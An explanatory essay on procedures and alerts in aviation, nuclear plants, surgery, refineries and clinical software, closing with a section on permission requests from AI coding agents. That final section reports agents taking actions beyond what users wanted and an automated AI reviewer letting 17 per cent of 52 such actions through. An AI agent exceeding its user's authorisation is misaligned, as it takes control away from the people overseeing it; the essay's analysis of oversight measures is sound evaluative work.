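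The airline's procedure for smoke of unknown origin had the crew switch off groups of electrical equipment one after another and wait to see whether the smoke cleared. The flight could end before the crew finished, since such a procedure could take 20 to 30 minutes according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigated the accident.

The board judged that an earlier diversion would not have saved flight 111. Investigators calculated how quickly the aircraft could have reached Halifax from points along its path after the pilots first noticed the smell. In every case, the fire would have made a safe landing impossible before the aircraft got there. The accident is therefore poor evidence that the pilots lost the aircraft by hesitating or by following the procedure too closely.

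Evidence from other fires supports landing early. The Canadian board reviewed 15 serious in-flight fires and found that the time from discovery to the end of the flight ranged from 5 to 35 minutes. A crew that smells smoke can't tell how much time it has. If it has 30 minutes and the runway is 15 minutes away, it will land in time if it diverts at once, but not if it first spends 20 minutes looking for the cause. The board recommended that crews prepare to land without delay when smoke appears from an unknown source.

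In 2005 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, published a template for smoke, fire and fumes procedures on which aircraft makers, airlines and pilots' unions had worked together. Its main instructions run roughly as follows:

1. Remember that a diversion may be necessary.
2. Put on oxygen masks and goggles if needed, and establish communication.
3. Carry out the manufacturer's first steps against the most likely sources. These should be quick, simple and reversible.
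4. If the source is obvious and the crew can put it out quickly, do so.
5. Otherwise, begin a diversion to the nearest suitable airport and continue the procedure on the way.
6. If the situation becomes unmanageable, consider landing immediately.

The important change is at step 5, where the crew turns towards an airport before knowing the cause. The rule about reversible actions can also justify this. If the smoke clears and the crew is sure the fire is out, they can reconsider the diversion, but they can't recover minutes spent flying away from a runway.

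The template also has the crew stop troubleshooting when landing is imminent. Pilots learn to complete their checklists, so they need explicit permission to leave this one unfinished. Near the ground, it is more important to fly the aircraft and prepare to evacuate than to switch off the next group of circuits.

"Unmanageable" is a weak stop condition because two pilots in the same smoke may disagree about whether it applies. A more precise condition could list observations, such as flames the crew cannot put out, smoke that keeps thickening after the first steps, or the loss of essential instruments. The list would not cover every fire, so the captain would still need the authority to land sooner. The condition needs to be precise because an immediate landing may mean coming down in the sea or a field, which can kill people even when the fire would not have.

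### Starting from the operation

The smoke procedure on flight 111 was mainly about finding a faulty circuit. The crew also had to navigate to an unfamiliar airport, descend, reduce the aircraft's weight and prepare the cabin. A procedure written around the equipment can easily leave out such work.

Barshi and colleagues explain that manufacturers sell the same aircraft all over the world. They therefore write procedures that mostly cover what the machine requires, and can't adapt them to each airline's routes, staff and airports. Airline managers made the same point to Degani and Wiener: "they design and build airplanes, we fly passengers." Yet most airlines adopted the manufacturers' emergency procedures with few changes.

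A pilot reported to NASA that an engine had stopped at 28,000 feet and two attempts to restart it had failed. The aircraft landed nearly half an hour later, 13,000 pounds overweight. The pilot complained that the airline's procedures dealt mainly with engine failure at or just after takeoff and gave almost no guidance on priorities at altitude. Between calls to controllers, flight attendants and passengers, the two pilots had to look in several places for the altitude they could hold, the permissible landing weight and the restart procedure.

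Barshi and colleagues start from the interaction of three things: the technology, the people who use it and the environment in which they work. Their method has seven steps:

1. Decide whether a procedure is needed or needs changing.
2. Set up a process with enough time and the right experts.
3. Study the problem, including the tasks people have to perform.
4. Work out a solution.
5. Write the procedure.
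6. Introduce it.
7. Monitor how people use it.

Most of the design work comes before the writing. At the fourth step, the developers draft a procedure for one task, analyse it, and remove conflicts with other work. They then build and test a procedure for the whole phase of flight, such as taxiing. At this stage they would find any tasks that look reasonable separately but need the same pilot at the same moment.

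For flight 255, the method would rule out repairs such as printing "FLAPS" in larger letters on the taxi checklist, because a crew that forgets the checklist won't see them. Barshi and colleagues warn against such "band-aid" solutions. A study of the whole taxi would cover how the flap handle works, how much the first officer has to do, and when runway changes and radio calls tend to arrive. One possible result is to have the crew set the flaps after the ground staff have moved clear but before the captain releases the parking brake. The step then has a cue that occurs on every flight, and it comes before most of the interruptions.

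The same approach can find faults in a single phrase. One airline's written procedure had a ground crew member tell the pilots, "Cleared to start engines." Experienced staff usually named the engine, because colleagues might still be loading bags on the right side of the aircraft. A trainee used the official words while people were working there. The captain thought the call sounded wrong and asked which engine the trainee meant. Degani and Wiener would include the engine number in the official call.

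Degani and Wiener also found managers who could not remember why their own procedures had a particular order. Some were presumably keeping steps for reasons that no longer applied, while others could have removed a safeguard without knowing it. Degani and Wiener recommend recording the reason for each sequence and testing important procedures in a simulator with ordinary line pilots, under different workloads and in different weather. A test of the flap procedure should include a late runway change, a missed turn and a radio call in the middle of the checklist.

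## When following the procedure helps and when it does not, 1994–2026

Simulators can also show what a crew does when the written steps don't fit the event. By the early 1990s, American reactor crews had function-based procedures that specified what to check and do at each step, and the NRC wanted to know how much operators still had to work out themselves. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) gave crews at two plants simulated emergencies that the procedures only partly covered, in a study titled *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*.

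Up to 11 crews at each plant took part during their regular refresher training, and the researchers analysed videos of 38 runs. A full crew had five people. One read the procedures aloud and directed the work, two operated the controls, a shift supervisor approved important decisions, and a technical advisor watched the state of the plant.

| Simulated emergency | Crews | What the procedures left to the crew |
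|---|---|---|
| Reactor water leaks into a low-pressure cooling system | 11 | Finding and isolating the leak |
| The same leak spreads into a second cooling system | 9 | Getting to the instructions for this kind of leak |
| The steam generators lose their water supply, and a relief valve leaks | 8 | Deciding when to start emergency injection |
| The same, but the crew restores the water supply | 10 | Deciding whether to obey steps that could undo the repair |

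### What the reactor crews did

In the second emergency, the plant had a procedure for the leak, but the written instructions did not lead eight of the nine crews to it. At the step that led to it, crews had to check for radiation in a neighbouring building. Six crews reached this step before the radiation appeared, found none and moved on, and they had no reason under the rules to return. The other two had switched to another procedure before reaching the step.

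All nine crews found that something was wrong in the low-pressure system, although the researchers had suppressed its main alert. Most did so by asking why a tank inside the containment building was filling up and checking each pipe that could feed it. Three opened the leak procedure on their own initiative. In one of these three, the shift supervisor had seen that the tank had burst but hadn't told the person reading the procedure. That crew discovered the problem late, when a pump's pressure didn't drop as expected.

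The third emergency resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The relief valve on the pressurizer leaked although its indicator read closed. The procedure had told the crew to block the automatic start of emergency injection, and a caution just before that step said they might later have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions did degrade, and in some runs a steam bubble formed in the reactor vessel. Only one of the eight crews decided to start the injection, and its technical advisor wanted to wait. Six crews said afterwards that they had thought they could not act until they met an explicit criterion elsewhere in the procedures.

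Injection would have helped the reactor but might have delayed the return of water to the steam generators. Most crews did not weigh the two because they did not realise that the choice was theirs. Half had not read the caution aloud. At the other plant, where nine of ten crews read the same caution aloud, some thought that a pressurizer level below 17 per cent was enough to count as degraded. Permission to use judgement needs its own numbered step and a description of what the operator should weigh.

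In the fourth emergency, the crews restored the water supply by an unusual route and then returned to the procedure they had been using. That procedure called for closing the valves the water was now flowing through. All eight crews that got this far refused. "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again," one leader said.

The next decision, whether to start emergency injection, was harder. The procedure required injection if the reactor's pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. All seven crews that reached this step with the pressure too low skipped the injection because they thought their own cooling of the plant had caused the low pressure. Five crews were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking.

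| | No leak | Valve leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Crews that skipped the injection | 5 | 2 |
| Crews that started it | 0 | 0 |

At this step, the crews' judgement did not separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones. Their judgement had been better earlier, when five crews suspected the leak and closed a second valve to stop it. One of the two mistaken crews later noticed another sign of trouble and started the injection. In the other crew, everyone except the leader knew the scenario in advance and only supplied readings, so the mistake was the leader's alone.

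Judgement also helped crews follow the procedures, because it let them catch a mistake that an operator who only read and obeyed would have missed. Three crews overlooked an instruction to change to another procedure and continued in the wrong one. Within two steps, each crew reached an action that made no sense for the event they thought they had, realised something was wrong, and went back to find the missed instruction.

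These results can't show how often real emergencies go beyond what the procedures cover, because Roth and colleagues chose such events. They also had no comparison group of crews who followed every step by rote. They do note that such crews would eventually have reached instructions that prevented severe core damage, but only after the plant's condition had become considerably worse.

### The evidence from surgery

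Studies in hospitals are much larger, but most concern a checklist that mainly confirms completed work. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the antibiotics and the sponge count. The team confirms the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients from before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 from afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries.

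| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Major complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, four hospitals in richer countries | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Deaths, four hospitals in poorer countries | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Patients who received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |

The study had no control group, so the surprisingly large effect of a one-page checklist, a halving of deaths, could partly reflect other improvements at those hospitals in the same months. The numbers of deaths were also small. At the hospitals in richer countries, the rates correspond to about 17 deaths before the checklist and 12 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

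In a much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption (109,341 patients) and the three months after (106,360 patients). Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a drop of about 8.5 per cent that was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a reduction of about a fifth to a slight increase. Complications barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Ontario's hospitals may therefore have had a modest benefit, but not a halving of deaths.

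Several differences could explain the gap:

- **Room for improvement.** Patients in the eight-hospital study were about twice as likely to die before the checklist arrived. Even there, the drop in deaths was statistically significant only in the poorer countries.
- **How the checklist arrived.** Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from management, training and a report on its own weak points. Staff also adjusted the list to fit their work. Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists under a provincial policy, and their high rates of compliance were self-reported. A ticked box doesn't show whether anyone stopped to listen.
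- **How researchers counted harm.** Haynes and colleagues had trained staff follow patients through their charts, whereas the Ontario figures came from administrative records, which probably miss many complications.

Many supporters of checklists favor the second explanation. It is plausible, but it also lets them blame any failure on the hospital. Even the well-supported hospitals omitted at least one of the six tracked measures for more than two in five patients, so having the checklist did not ensure that staff followed it.

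Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American comparison of 6,935 patients in which the death rate went from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. In the same study, wound infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but the other six types of surgery showed no significant change. With seven types to compare, the chance that at least one would reach the usual threshold for significance by luck is about 30 per cent. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies up to 2021 and lists none of them as randomised.

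Studies that compare users with non-users are particularly easy to misread. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports 62 per cent fewer deaths at a Brazilian heart hospital where teams used the checklist, but a team may skip a checklist because the patient is already dying. In Ethiopia, the national survey *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* linked adherence to fewer deaths around surgery, but the hospitals that keep using a checklist may be the better-staffed ones.

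A randomised trial in Norway avoids much of this trouble. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent and deaths from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. On balance, the checklist probably prevents some complications when a hospital introduces it with care, but its effect on deaths is uncertain.

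**Crisis checklists** are closer to the procedures a supervisor uses, because the team reads each action and then does it. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had the written lists for half its emergencies, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6 per cent of the life-saving steps with the lists and 23 per cent without them.

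That is strong evidence against relying on memory in a rare emergency, even for professionals. But the researchers counted steps taken with simulated patients, so they couldn't measure how many lives those steps would save. They also tested only emergencies that the lists covered. Their result is compatible with that of the reactor study, because Arriaga and colleagues tested whether people do better with a suitable procedure, while the reactor study tested what people do when the procedure is unsuitable.

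### A rule or a resource

Researchers who study safety disagree about what a procedure is for. On one view it is a rule, the best way of doing the job as worked out in advance, and people should follow it exactly. On the other it is a resource that skilled people draw on, along with what they know and what they can see. Dekker (2003) contrasted the two in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* and argued for the second. Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed the research on both in *Working to rule, or working safely?*

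The first argument for strict adherence is that people judge less reliably under pressure. The crew at Three Mile Island had a reason for cutting the injection, and so did the two crews that wrongly skipped it in the simulator. A mistaken explanation feels the same as a correct one to the person who believes it. The people who wrote the procedure had months to analyse the event, consult engineers and try the steps in a simulator. Following the procedure also lets colleagues predict what a person will do next.

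Departures from a procedure can also spread. If someone skips a check and nothing happens, skipping it can become normal. Most checks find nothing wrong on most days, so the check will keep seeming unnecessary until there is a fault it would have caught. The IAEA therefore treats using procedures "in the expected manner" as a sign of a plant's safety culture.

Advocates of the other view can reply that strict adherence prevents only one of two errors. Dekker's title names both: people can fail to adapt when the procedure doesn't fit, or adapt it and get it wrong. Both happened in the simulator runs, where six crews waited for a criterion while the reactor deteriorated and two skipped an injection they needed. A manager who punishes every departure from procedure will get fewer failed adaptations but more failures to adapt. Hale and Borys's title points to another difficulty. "Working to rule"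 is a form of industrial action in which staff follow every rule to the letter, and it works as a protest because the job depends on their usual adjustments.

Punishing departures from a procedure can also lead people to hide them. In the second reactor emergency, one step required crews to judge whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". Six crews reached this step with the pressure falling, and four of them called it stable because they attributed the fall to their own cooling and wanted to move on. They may well have been right about the cause, but anyone reading the record would conclude that the pressure had been stable. In the fourth emergency, a leader who agreed that injection was unnecessary still said, "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble".

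Neither view fits all of this evidence. The surgical crises support following the procedure, as long as it is the right one. Strict adherence would have required the reactor crews to shut off the water they had just restored, which is hard to defend. But the freedom to use judgement didn't help at the injection step, where every crew reached the same conclusion whether or not the valve was leaking.

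Roth and colleagues conclude that operators need to understand the plant well enough to handle what the procedures don't cover. That seems right, but it doesn't tell an operator when to trust that understanding over the page. The answer depends partly on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the protective step is needed, *M* the harm from wrongly skipping it and *U* the harm from doing it unnecessarily. Skipping is better only if

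*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *U*, or equivalently *p* < *U* / (*U* + *M*).

If wrongly skipping the step would be nine times as harmful as performing it unnecessarily, the crew should skip it only when the chance that it's needed is below 10 per cent. "Probably just the cooldown" doesn't meet that standard. No crew will work this out in an emergency, but the writer can compare the two harms beforehand to decide how much evidence the crew needs before skipping the step.

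Hale and Borys try to combine the views by having managers monitor how people use the rules and revise them when exceptions keep occurring. The writer also has a duty, which is to put foreseeable exceptions in the steps. The background document for the reactor procedures described how a crew might return to a procedure and undo its own repair, and it called for judgement in such cases. That guidance would have been more useful on the page with the step to close the valves, written, for example, as "IF water is reaching the steam generators through these valves, THEN leave them open and go to the next step."

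### What a procedure should say about departures

Some exceptions will remain that nobody foresaw. Two American regulations provide for them by specifying who may authorise a departure from the rules and for what reason, and by making that person answerable afterwards. In an emergency, a nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and staff cannot immediately see a permitted action that would protect the public as well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour. An airline captain may break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if asked.

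**Who may depart.** Anyone should be able to propose a departure, but one named person should decide, after a second qualified person has agreed. The second person should also check the relevant readings, because agreement alone can be mistaken. In one of the crews that wrongly skipped the injection, the shift supervisor had also concluded that there was no leak. A crew that really had no leak handled this better. Its technical advisor checked the radiation monitors, containment pressure and pump seals for signs of a leak before the crew carried on without injection. The procedure should list the readings to check wherever skipping a step would be dangerous.

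A reasonable rule for supervisors who work alone is that they may always bring the system to its safe state without permission, but must reach a second person before skipping a protective step or restarting the system. This assumes that the writer has identified a safe state.

**On what grounds.** Three seem sufficient:

- The step is impossible, for example because the equipment has failed.
- The step would undo something that is now keeping the system safe.
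- The situation differs from the one the procedure assumes, harm is likely before anyone can find a better procedure, and the person can name the reading that shows the difference.

The list does not include saving time or the belief that an alarming reading must be false. If a supervisor suspects an instrument is wrong, the procedure should require them to compare it with another.

**What to announce.** Anyone who departs from a procedure should say which step they are leaving, what they will do instead, why, and what would prove them wrong. One crew did this well when the pressurizer level fell below the limit for injection. The technical advisor argued that the crew's own cooling had caused the fall. The leader agreed to wait, but told the operator to report if the level could not be held, in which case they would inject. This gave the crew a condition for ending the departure if there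 was a leak. The level recovered.

Somebody should also keep working through the procedure. In the two leak emergencies, some crews split into two groups, one looking for the leak and the other continuing with the steps. They began cooling the plant down after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The crews chose their own way of working, so better crews may have been more inclined to split. Splitting is also risky, because one group can disable equipment the other is about to use. This nearly happened in one crew, but the two groups avoided it because they were telling each other what they were doing.

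When a crew departs from the procedure, a short entry is enough during the event. It should give the time, the step number, the actual reading, the action taken and the names of those who decided. The crews that called a falling pressure stable could have written "falling, because of our cooldown; continuing", which is accurate and takes a few seconds longer. Afterwards, the entry should go to whoever maintains the procedure, even if the departure turned out well. Otherwise that person will hear only about departures that ended in an accident, and won't learn if every crew is skipping the same step.

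## Repeated warnings and alerts, 1994–2026

In the reactor study, four of the eight crews that might have needed to start emergency injection by hand never read the caution about it aloud. Printing the caution twice would reach some readers who missed it the first time, but it would also give everyone else more to skip. Alerts raise the same problem on a larger scale because a machine can repeat one thousands of times. Most of the numerical evidence comes from alerts.

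### Habituation and overload

People respond less to a signal they have encountered many times. Psychologists call this habituation, and it can happen with a single alert that appears once a day. People can also miss a signal, even a new one, because too many others arrive with it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call the two mechanisms desensitization and cognitive overload. They note that "alert fatigue" usually covers both, although the remedies differ.

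| | Habituation | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The same signal keeps coming back, perhaps weeks apart. | Many signals compete for attention. |
| Sign in the records | Responses to one alert decline over time, even on quiet days. | Responses decline when more alerts arrive together. |
| An unfamiliar signal | People will probably notice it. | People may miss it among the others. |
| Remedy | Retire old signals or change their appearance. | Send fewer signals and rank the rest. |

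The wrong remedy can fail or make the problem worse. Giving each alert a new colour will further confuse an operator who is struggling with 200 of them. Cutting alerts from ten a day to two may do little for an operator who stopped reading one of those two last year.

People also learn which alerts are usually false. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 patients, of whom ten are in danger. It detects all ten but also raises a false alert for 1 per cent of the others, or about 100 patients. Only one alert in 11 is real, and a nurse who responds slowly has correctly learned that most of them are false. A new sound might get the nurse's attention back, but it wouldn't make the alerts more accurate. Ancker and colleagues count uninformative alerts as a source of overload because someone has to sort them from the useful ones.

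### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The outlet valve on one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and pumps kept filling the vessel although it could not drain. The excess liquid reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the storm, injuring 26 people.

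The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms (the refinery term for alerts) in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Two operators had to deal with them. At ten seconds per alarm, one person would have needed about 46 minutes to get through them. The priority rankings gave the operators little help, because the control system classed 87 per cent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority.

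The operators at Milford Haven were overloaded with alarms, and habituation need not have played any part. The useful alarms appeared among hundreds of others, and the displays gave no overview that would have let the operators manage without them. HSE recommended displays that compare what enters a process with what leaves it. Such a comparison could have shown that a vessel was filling without draining, regardless of what the screen showed for the valve.

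Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, because the operators would still have faced a false valve reading and a damaged plant. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance of instruments, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems with benchmarks for how many alarms an operator can handle. It rates an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, it rates up to ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. The American standard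 ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, similarly classes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and the alarms at Milford Haven came at about 25 times that rate.

These limits rest mainly on surveys and engineering judgement, so the limit of ten alarms is approximate. Daily averages can also hide bursts of alarms. One alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day, but a plant would have the same average if all 144 came in half an hour, which would be a serious problem. Managers therefore also need to count the alarms in the worst ten minutes.

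A procedure can help in an alarm flood by telling the supervisor what to look at instead of the alarm list. For a process like the one at Milford Haven, the entry procedure might direct the crew to check the level in each main vessel and compare the flows in and out, and give a limit at which to shut the unit down. The crew could then keep monitoring the plant for a few minutes without reading most of the list.

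### Computer security messages

Computer users face a milder version of the problem with the messages that appear when they visit a suspicious website or install a program. These messages are alerts, although people call them "security warnings".

Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security messages repeatedly while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a message and kept falling with further viewings. It fell less when the researchers varied the message's appearance. A drop in brain activity doesn't prove that someone will ignore a message, because recognising a familiar image takes less effort than studying a new one, and a person may recognise a danger quickly and still avoid it.

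Vance and colleagues (2018) tested both attention and behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week, and found that attention declined with exposure but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and received messages about the permissions each app requested, some of which were plainly risky. People heeded the messages less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower among those whose messages changed in appearance. The experiment is good evidence that habituation affects what people do outside the laboratory.

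People don't necessarily ignore security messages. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million of them in Chrome and Firefox.

| Message | Chrome users who continued anyway | Firefox users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The site may contain harmful software | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| The site may be a fraud | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 70.2% | 33.0% |

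The last row shows the largest gap. One possible reason is that Firefox, by default, remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on later visits. Chrome users may therefore have seen more repeated warnings and learned to click past them. But Firefox also made people click more times to continue, and the two browsers had different users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition.

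Varying a message's appearance is difficult in a written procedure. HPOG wants symbols to stay the same throughout a company's procedures and to match those on the equipment, so that workers know what they mean. A warning that looked different on each page might keep people's attention but be harder to recognize. It also wouldn't help anyone who had too many warnings to read.

### Reminders in the clinic

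Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the effects of habituation and overload on how clinicians respond to alerts from medical records software. They followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The software issued about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

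About a quarter of the reminders (26.2 per cent for the typical clinician) were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. For drug alerts the share was 31.8 per cent. Two patterns stood out for the reminders:

- Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30 per cent lower rate of acceptance.
- Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10 per cent lower rate.

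Each additional reminder per visit multiplies the predicted acceptance rate by 0.7. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20 per cent of them, the model predicts that a similar clinician with five will accept about 10 per cent (20 × 0.7 × 0.7). The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, so volume of work alone doesn't seem to explain why clinicians dismissed reminders.

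Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by plotting the response to six newly introduced reminders. Only the response to the flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then declined, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the evidence fitted overload rather than habituation.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Six reminders are very few, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to the whole format before the new ones arrived. In an earlier randomised trial, which Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients to clinical trials fell slowly, from about 50 per cent at first to 35 per cent after 36 weeks.

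The result for overload has a weakness of its own, because cause and effect may be reversed. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a vaccination, the vaccination is still due, and the software will probably repeat the reminder at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the number had no effect on their attention. The analysis also compared clinicians with one another and didn't test whether the same clinician accepts fewer reminders on visits that produce more of them. One finding points against overload, since clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders.

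Other studies give some support to the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 per cent of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86 per cent afterwards. In another study, of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding matters more than a general override rate because it concerns alerts that people should have obeyed. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

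Poor timing may be another reason people dismiss alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. The reminders in New York usually appeared at that moment too. Timing may therefore explain some of the poor response to them, and changing their colour or repeating them less often would not fix that.

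*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review of continuous patient monitoring, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. These counts don't measure how much harm or good the alerts did. In some hospitals, staff disabled the alerts altogether, a clear sign that they considered them worse than no alerts.

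A clinician's first response to an alert was a good predictor of their response to repeats. Clinicians overrode 87.9 per cent of later repeats of a reminder for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 51.9 per cent if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 per cent. Repeating an alert after an override rarely changed the decision, so it mostly took up time. Some of the original overrides may have been mistakes, but repeating the alert rarely corrected those either.

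### Warnings inside work procedures

Readers can pass a warning in a procedure without clicking anything, because it doesn't interrupt them. According to Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, people who are more familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. How familiar they feel is only loosely related to how much they have used the product. A technician may therefore skim the warnings for a new pump because it looks like the old one.

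Designers commonly respond by making warnings stand out. In *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures* (2023), Hendricks, Peres and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested whether this works for hazard statements, their term for warnings in work procedures. They ran a laboratory experiment and then a realistic simulation. They varied whether a warning had an alert icon, a box around it or highlighting, and recorded whether people took the precaution it called for.

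None of the three features improved compliance, and adding more of them didn't help. In both experiments, people were less likely to take the precaution when the warning had an icon. In *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements*, an article from the university's health news service, Vital Record, Peres said the laboratory experiment had begun as a trial run for the simulation. The result surprised the team, who wanted more data before presenting it. Peres said they had since found the same effect in other studies, and called for other researchers to repeat the work.

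Workers may have learned to associate the yellow triangle, which is meant to attract attention, with text they can safely skip. But the experiments measured whether people took the precaution, not whether they read the warning. The difference matters because people who never see a warning need a different fix from people who read it and disagree.

The choice of symbol and heading may matter even less. In *Symbol Designs And Signal Words*, Peres, Thomas and Tharpe compared symbols showing the hazard, its consequence or the precaution, and found no effect on whether people took the precaution. Few of the workers they asked knew the correct definitions of "caution" and "warning". HPOG's grades of danger, warning and caution are of little use to readers who can't tell them apart. Peres and colleagues conclude that procedure writers should spend their time on something else.

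Experiments on where to place warnings are more encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Warnings* (1987), Wogalter and colleagues had people do a chemistry task whose instructions contained a warning to wear a mask and gloves. More people wore them when the warning came before the instructions than when it came after. In *Effect of Location and Presentation Format* (1994), Frantz found that users of household products were more likely to read and follow precautions placed among the directions for use than those in a separate section. Both results support printing a warning directly before its step. However, the participants were new to the task, and experienced crews may read differently.

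The Texas experiments therefore give little support to HPOG's advice to put safety messages in boxes with a symbol on the left, at least as a way to change behaviour. A box can still help by separating the warning from the steps, but an essential precaution such as putting on gloves belongs in a numbered step.

### When an AI agent asks for permission

An AI agent that writes software may ask its user for permission before it changes a file, runs a command or connects to a website. Each request is an alert that requires a decision, and a long task can produce dozens. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests.

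It is tempting to conclude that users have stopped reading. The number doesn't show that. If 93 per cent of the requests are reasonable, an attentive user should approve about 93 per cent of them. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do harm, and two supervisors review them:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 20 of 20 | 50 of 980 | 93% |
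| Supervisor B | 0 of 20 | 70 of 980 | 93% |

Supervisors A and B have the same approval rate, even though A is an excellent safeguard and B is useless. The clinical records have a similar limitation. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. They may have been more careful, or may have known less pharmacology and deferred to the software, so the acceptance rates don't show which group was right.

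The easy response also differs between the two settings. A tired doctor dismisses the alert and carries on with the prescription, while a tired programmer approves the agent's request. Inattention therefore lowers the rate at which doctors accept alerts but raises the rate at which programmers approve requests.

An approval rate measures how often interruptions changed the outcome. At 93 per cent, the user stopped work to approve about 13 requests for every one refused, which is a reason to ask fewer questions whether or not users have become habituated.

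Anthropic reported in October 2025 that a sandbox had reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in its internal use. A sandbox is an enclosed area in which the agent can reach only approved files and websites, so it doesn't need to ask about each action inside. If a user approves 93 of 100 requests, and a sandbox then removes 84 of those 93, the user sees 16 requests and approves nine, or 56 per cent. The approval rate has fallen although the user's judgement is the same, so comparing approval rates before and after such a change would not measure attention.

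The automatic mode in the 2026 post has another AI model review actions in place of the user. By Anthropic's own figures, this reviewer let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The mode asks the user fewer questions but misses some of these actions. Whether that is better than asking a person depends on how many of the same 52 actions a user with a queue of requests would have stopped, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

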